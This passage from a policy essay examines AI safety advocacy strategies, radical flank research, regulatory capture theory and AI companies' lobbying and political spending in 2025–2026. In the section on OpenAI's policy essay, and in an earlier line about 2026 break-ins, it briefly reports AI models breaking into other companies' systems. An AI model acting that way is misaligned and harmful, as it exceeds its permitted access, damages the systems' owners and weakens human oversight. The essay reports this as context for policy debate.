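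Disclosure would help, but how it is done matters. Wang found most of his links in public records and on the groups' own websites, so few were secret, but readers still learned of them all at once and from an opponent. A fellowship that lists each fellow, host office and funder on one page leaves a reporter much less to uncover. Horizon's critics asked for something close to that in 2023.

### Quiet work or open campaigning

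AI safety advocates have argued among themselves about these costs since at least 2023. That October, in *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky wrote, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now". Because the decision wasn't his, he backed a policy that people who doubted the risk could also accept, in which companies commit to stop at defined levels of danger. His marriage gave him a financial interest in Anthropic, which had just adopted such a policy. He disclosed that interest, but the case shows why moderates find it hard to look disinterested.

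Leicht made a different case for restraint in *Don't Build an AI Safety Movement* (2025). He expected a mass movement to be hard to steer and to undermine technical advocates' credibility with policymakers. The local votes on data centres partly support him, because the voters' anger had little to do with model safety.

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, took the opposite view in their 2023 essay, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They accused colleagues of publicly supporting much weaker measures than the halt they privately believed was necessary. They argued that this misled officials and made anyone who did ask for a halt look extreme.

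In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urged people in government to "say what they actually believe about AI dangers, loudly and often". He argued that an adviser who mentions extinction as if it were embarrassing teaches the listener to be embarrassed by it. He pointed out that former senior officials had responded warmly to his own blunt book. But former officials risk less than serving ones, and people who disliked the book had no reason to endorse it.

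Much of the dispute depends on how officials react when someone tells them that AI could kill everyone, and nobody has tested this properly. Reactions probably vary from official to official. More than 100 British parliamentarians signed ControlAI's statement after blunt briefings, while Trump called such warnings a hoax.

The two sides also disagree about whether a weak law helps. Such a law may use up a policy window, but so far there is little sign of that in AI policy, where stronger bills followed California's mild law.

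Starting in 2007, American environmental groups tried an inside strategy on a large scale. The Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and others joined companies such as General Electric and Duke Energy in the US Climate Action Partnership. The coalition's plan, which included free emission permits to win over industry, shaped the Waxman-Markey climate bill. The House passed the bill in 2009 by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it.

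In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol argued that the groups had bargained in Washington while their opponents organised voters around the country. Wavering senators then heard from angry constituents on only one side. Others blamed the recession and the need for 60 votes. The failure shows that a movement can make large concessions to gain access and still lose, though one case can't show that a popular campaign would have done better.

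### Do radicals make moderates look reasonable?

Some campaigners think the quarrel between inside work and public advocacy is unnecessary because each helps the other. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, in *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public* (2023), called public advocacy a "large and neglected opportunity" that would complement inside work. On this view, an official who has walked past protesters demanding a halt to AI will find a request for safety tests modest. Sociologists call the influence of radicals on the fortunes of moderates a radical flank effect, which can be positive or negative.

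Herbert Haines found a positive radical flank effect in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984). As some Black organisations became more militant in the 1960s, moderate groups such as the National Urban League received much more money from outside donors. But the moderates were also winning victories and riots were frightening donors, so the militant groups don't account for the whole increase.

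Experiments isolate the effect of a radical faction better. In two studies, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) had 2,772 people read about animal rights or climate movements with a moderate and a radical faction. When the radical faction used extreme tactics, people supported the moderate faction more because it seemed less radical by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

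Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect outside the laboratory by surveying about 1,400 British people before and after the group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Support for Friends of the Earth rose only from about 50% to 53%, and the researchers did not find that the protests increased support for climate policies.

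Other studies are less encouraging. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found that extreme protests reduced support for the movements behind them. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) examined 106 mass nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, mostly against governments or occupying powers. On average, having an armed movement alongside did not make these campaigns more likely to succeed, and it tended to reduce participation, which hurt their chances. AI protests are far milder than armed revolt, so this result is mainly a warning about violence.

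The research gives Elmore's claim limited support. It mostly measures donations and public opinion, whereas an adviser needs a minister or committee chair to change a decision. The experiments also suggest that radical demands alone may not help moderates, and most AI safety campaigners combine radical demands with conventional tactics, such as briefing legislators about a halt to AI, rather than disruptive ones, such as blocking a motorway.

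A positive effect also requires the audience to tell the factions apart. Newsom could do this with California's two bills, but the White House memo described donors, researchers and company executives as parts of a single network. An official who believed that account would see no moderate faction to prefer, and might blame an AI safety adviser inside government for every protest.

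## When does access turn into capture?

Officials can't write sensible rules for an industry without talking to the people in it, so a company's access is not evidence of wrongdoing. The worry is capture, the steady shift of policy away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry. In the AI debate, some people accuse companies and investors close to President Trump of weakening his administration's rules. Others accuse AI safety advocates of promoting rules that would protect the largest developers from competition.

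### Why industries tend to win

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. One of his examples was the American quota on oil imports, which cost the country at least $5 billion a year. He thought the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Refiners preferred the quota because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm that entered the business. Stigler expected that any industry with enough political power would ask the state to keep newcomers out.

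Voters put up with such policies because each of them loses so little. Spread over about 200 million Americans, $5 billion came to $25 each, too little to justify the time it takes to understand oil quotas. Each large refiner had millions at stake. ProMarket (2021), published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces this reasoning to the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued that small, compact groups organise more easily than large ones.

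Stigler also looked at state weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, and so couldn't compete with the trains, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks and where the roads were better, so the railways didn't always get the limits they wanted. A critic in ProMarket says that Stigler "overclaims" with his phrase "as a rule".

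Stigler's argument partly fits frontier AI, because a handful of companies have billions at stake while everyone else has a small and uncertain interest in safer models. But the companies disagree about regulation, and they have organised opponents. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants AI companies to respect copyright, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

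### Admiration and dependence

In Stigler's theory, officials respond to votes and money. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) tried to explain why American bank regulators spent two decades loosening rules even though many of them seemed to believe they were serving the public. He suggested that officials adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially, and he called this cultural capture.

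Experiments support the psychological explanation of capture. Kwak describes one in which people in a bargaining game offered more money to players labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the experimenters had assigned the labels more or less at random. He also tells of a bank executive who introduced himself to an employee of the bank's regular regulator, thinking the person worked for the new consumer protection bureau. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

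It is hard to show that admiration changed a particular decision, since an official could always hold a belief for other reasons. "I completely concede the identification problem," Kwak wrote in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). AI policy has many suggestive scenes. In September 2026, for example, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, interrupted an interview on stage to take a call from Trump. But the theory applies just as well to AI safety specialists. White House officials who had worked at the same think tank may have trusted each other's judgement partly because they were colleagues.

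Officials can also depend on a company for facts. The law professor Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for companies overwhelming an agency with technical material it has to read. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. The study gives little support to the idea that companies capture AI policy through comments alone.

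That result covers only one route to capture, and probably not the one that matters most for frontier models. A company that can phone a cabinet secretary doesn't need to overwhelm officials with detail. It can also withhold information, because only the developer knows how it trained a model and what went wrong in its internal tests. Officials learned of the 2026 break-ins because developers disclosed them.

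### What would count as proof

In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the industry's federal regulator. The regulator, he wrote, could be made "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that the letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected.

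They ask anyone who alleges capture to establish three things:

- What the public interest required, in terms specific enough that someone could show the account to be wrong.
- That policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
- That the industry intended this and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

A company's motive isn't enough to establish capture, and neither is its gain from a rule, because almost any rule leaves somebody better off. Their definition also requires that policy bend "consistently or repeatedly", so one lost argument doesn't qualify.

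Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, the industry reduces the benefit of a regulation, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced entirely. They call it corrosive capture when firms get rules weakened, whereas Stigler had worried mainly about firms that wanted more regulation to keep out competitors.

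The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls this definition exceptionally demanding because people rarely agree on what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss's own best example is the agency that once controlled which airlines could fly, and even there they think the proof is incomplete. Because almost no case meets the definition, it can't distinguish industries that have captured their regulators from those that haven't, but it can help identify which part of an accusation lacks evidence.

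### An early map of influence on AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, mostly in the United States. They showed each expert a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. The experts most often named these:

| Channel | Interviews | What it involves |
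|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering debate, for instance by warning that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research and posts |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details such as what data a model learned from |
| Status | 7 | Politicians' wish to be close to famous executives |
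| Media capture | 7 | Reaching officials through the press |

Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about rules that would shut out competitors. Only three interviews mentioned using regulation to affect competition. One economist said that barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model cost a billion dollars.

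The numbers reflect what experts noticed, so a channel that is hard to see may score low. The list of channels may also have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues left out people then working for developers of general-purpose models, who might have described the same meetings as helpful advice. Wei was also a fellow at RAND, which had received money from Open Philanthropy, so people who suspect safety advocates of capture may discount the finding about competition.

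The experts also named 14 goals that AI regulation should serve. That makes Carpenter and Moss's first requirement very hard to meet, because a rule that fails one goal may advance another.

### What researchers and reporters have counted since

Washington lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, by Bloomberg Government's count. The figure includes some work on other subjects, because firms do not have to divide a fee by topic, and the search terms cover self-driving cars and robotics. It excludes companies' own lobbying staff.

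Fortune (2026) reports that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent about $1.2 million (The Next Web, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026). Anthropic spent more in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, and its lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). Meta spent far more, $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

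Lobbying spending measures companies' effort to influence policy. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links the third-quarter rise in spending to bipartisan criticism and the prospect of regulation. If companies spend more when they are losing, a high total may be a sign of weak influence.

Staff moves are harder to count, and the evidence for AI is mostly individual examples. Wei and colleagues mention a top aide to Senator Schumer who went to Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first closed forum on AI. Kwak had better data for finance, where 148 former employees of the regulatory agencies registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010.

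Comparing companies' requests with published policy comes closer to measuring influence. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student paper by Dinesh from Georgetown University, compares the requests of seven companies with the AI Action Plan that the Trump administration published in July 2025. Meta had asked for a nationwide permit for data centres under the Clean Water Act, and the administration promised in the plan to explore one. OpenAI had asked for exemptions from environmental review, and the plan included some. Google, OpenAI and Meta had wanted looser export controls, but the plan called for stricter enforcement.

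Dinesh doesn't think the similarities can be a coincidence. But he compared the plan only with what companies wanted, so he can't rule out that officials got the same ideas from governors, think tanks or each other. The plan is also a statement of policy, not a law. Still, a match as specific as the one on the data centre permit is better evidence than a shared liking for deregulation in general.

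Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) took a broader approach in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three international summits. The most common patterns were spreading claims such as "regulation stifles innovation" and evading existing laws or interpreting them in disputed ways. The catalogue of tactics is useful, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard, an executive's claim that regulation stifles innovation isn't enough to show capture, because the claim may be right and officials may ignore it.

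### Did companies close to the White House weaken the rules?

The best evidence for the charge of capture is Trump's order on testing frontier models, where the review period fell from 90 days to 30. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, reports that Trump weakened the plan after David Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was an eternity in AI. The record is clearer than for most allegations of capture because it includes the text from before and after the intervention, a change that the industry wanted, and known calls to the president in between.

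To call this capture, a critic would have to show that it hurt the public interest, which depends on how long a competent test takes. The public lost little when Trump cut the period from 90 days to 30 if government testers can find a model's main dangers in that time, but it lost a great deal if they need two months. Carpenter and Moss also require that the industry knowingly push policy away from the public interest. Sacks and the others argued that a long delay would help China, and they may have believed it.

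There is some sign of a pattern, which would be more persuasive evidence of capture than a single order. Basu reported in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (2026) that the accord Trump and the companies signed in September relied on voluntary safeguards, company-led testing and outside reviews instead of federal mandates. The investor Marc Andreessen and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg sit on the president's science council, which Sacks co-chairs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a political committee that supports Trump.

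But the administration also imposed export controls on Anthropic and told developers to hire outside auditors. Trump disliked regulation anyway, so the companies may have been urging him to do what he already wanted. A White House spokesman said that Trump listens to a variety of experts and that his openness to technology leaders had widened America's lead. On present evidence, the June order is at most weak, corrosive capture, because a voluntary 30-day review is probably still better for the public than none.

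### Do safety rules protect large developers?

The *New York Post* article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports the opposite charge from some members of Congress, who suspect that Anthropic is using safety to shut out rivals. Anthropic has given $40 million to the political committee Public First Action. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, argued that regulation can help a company by holding back its competitors. Critics add that many advocates of such rules have personal or financial ties to Anthropic or its early funders.

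In principle, a safety law with fixed compliance costs burdens small companies more than large ones. A hypothetical cost of $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that policymakers who know little about a technology turn for advice to the dominant companies, which have their own interests. Lawmakers rushing to act after a scare are especially likely to do so.

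The laws passed so far don't fit the charge of capture well, because their main duties fall on the largest developers and spare small ones. A growing company could still face a sudden cost when it crossed the threshold for these duties. Licensing would be more concerning because it resembles the control of entry that Stigler described. The MONITOR Act, which would require approval for every advanced model, therefore deserves more scrutiny on this point than California's SB 53. But Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing in 2023, and safety advocates attacked the company's own draft bill in 2026 as too weak.

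The industry also has little history of this behaviour. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades. It gives at least as much weight to the risk that other groups threatened by AI, such as lawyers and universities, could use a regulator to protect themselves.

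Evidence of a motive and a great deal of money supports the second charge, but no rule has demonstrably shut out a competitor, and no document shows that anyone intended one to. Anthropic's money also doesn't always buy results. Groups affiliated with the company spent $10 million supporting Alex Bores in a New York congressional primary, which he lost. The charge would be much stronger with evidence that a company had estimated internally what a proposed law would cost its rivals, then lobbied for the most expensive version.

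Safety advocates could also distort policy without serving any company. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that activists may value safety more than the public does and pull regulation towards their own preferences. It is fair to ask whether the AI safety movement, which is small and well funded, does this. Polls showing broad support for AI guardrails are some evidence that it doesn't, but they don't measure how much growth or convenience voters would give up.

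### OpenAI declares the window open

On 9 September 2026, in the week when AI company employees were warning about extinction, OpenAI published an essay by its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Unlike Kingdon, Lehane mostly uses "window" to mean the time left before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it. He asked for:

- mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, including common tests, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting
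- shared measures of progress towards AI that improves itself, and shared standards for when development should slow or stop
- industry standards for monitoring models, with or without government support
- compatible international standards
- four California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, chatbots for children, and the screening of DNA orders.

Lehane opposed applying frontier rules to startups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. He didn't want safety rules to become a way of restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He also wanted states to adopt similar laws that Congress could later make national, without freezing the requirements in place.

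This was a large change from early 2025, when, according to Dinesh, OpenAI asked for a "voluntary partnership" with the federal government and for national policy to override state rules on frontier model security. Lehane acknowledged that the company had not previously endorsed some of the California bills, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

That explanation is believable, because models had improved quickly and OpenAI's own had broken into another company's systems. But the timing also suited a company that expected regulation and wanted a say in it. All four California bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI risked little by endorsing them. Several of the requests matched what OpenAI said it was already doing, such as monitoring its models. In 2024, one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had described this tactic, in which a large company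 gets its existing practices written into law, so that it pays little more while its competitors have to catch up.

The clearest sign that OpenAI has changed its view would be its support for a rule that would hurt it. Lehane wrote that governments should set standards for when to stop, but he did not say who could order a company to stop. The December bills in Congress would give the government that power, so OpenAI's lobbying on them will be better evidence of its view than the essay. Its private comments on drafts matter most, since Wei and colleagues noted that companies that support regulation in public often support it much less in private.

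Political spending is another test. Lehane listed New York's RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI had supported, yet Leading the Future, a committee Brockman helps fund, attacked the act's sponsor, Bores. Brockman's money isn't OpenAI's, so this doesn't prove bad faith. But if the committee kept attacking candidates for supporting the kind of rules Lehane wants, and OpenAI's leaders said nothing, the essay would look more like an attempt to set the terms. A third test is whether OpenAI still wants mandatory rules after the alarm has passed, as it should if it has changed its mind.

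### Safeguards and what they cost

Disclosing who pays an office's fellows is the easiest remedy, but it doesn't make their advice less biased and may even do harm. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), people guessed the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the guesses were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough. Disclosure probably works better when the readers are journalists and opponents, who are looking for bias.

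Recusal, in which an official stays out of decisions that affect her own interests, works well for a single contract or investigation but badly for frontier AI rules, because a rule for all large developers affects her former employer even if it doesn't name the company. Recusal also does nothing about cultural capture, since staying out of particular decisions doesn't stop the opinions of people she admires from influencing her.

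Cooling-off periods make officials wait before they work for, or lobby on behalf of, the companies they dealt with. They address a real problem, since Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. A delay makes such a job less valuable as a reward, but it may not remove the temptation, and it doesn't affect loyalties that people bring from industry. For an AI researcher, a two-year ban could rule out most of the employers who want her skills.

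Public evaluators with their own technical staff would make the government less dependent on what companies choose to tell it. Britain's institute has recruited such people, though it still needs companies' cooperation to test unreleased models. Three months of Meta's lobbying cost more than half the American unit's annual budget. A larger budget would help the unit, but its new staff would mostly come from the same few companies and universities, so some conflicts of interest would remain.

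Published test results help outsiders check the evaluators. An official who softened a verdict would risk being contradicted by independent researchers, and a company couldn't quietly negotiate a better grade. The government could withhold details that would help attackers while publishing its methods and conclusions. A fixed timetable would also help, because officials could otherwise publish only the results that suited them. CAISSI went months without publishing, which shows how easily an agency can stop when nothing requires it to continue.

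All of these remedies have greater drawbacks when they are stricter. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought few credible leaders on AI policy had no ties to industry and wouldn't want a job there later. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 people could run a government testing programme, 60 have recently worked for a frontier developer, and another 20 have taken money from a foundation with a stake in one. A ban on both groups would leave 20 candidates, some of whom wouldn't want the job.

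*Regulatory Capture and Quality* reaches a similar conclusion using a formal model. In the model, an industry produces more useful information when it has some chance of winning the regulator over, so a government that makes its regulator completely immune to industry influence may end up knowing less. The model shows that this trade-off can exist, but it doesn't measure how large it is for AI.

One way to limit the drawbacks of conflict-of-interest rules is to make them depend on the job. A director who decides whether a model is safe to release could have to sell any shares in AI companies and accept a long cooling-off period, while a technical adviser without decision-making power might only have to disclose her ties. American law already lets many officials postpone the tax on gains when they sell shares to avoid a conflict, although shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly.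 A flat ban on recent employees of frontier developers would be simpler to enforce, but it would have kept Collin Burns out of the government's testing unit under any president, even one who had no dispute with Anthropic.
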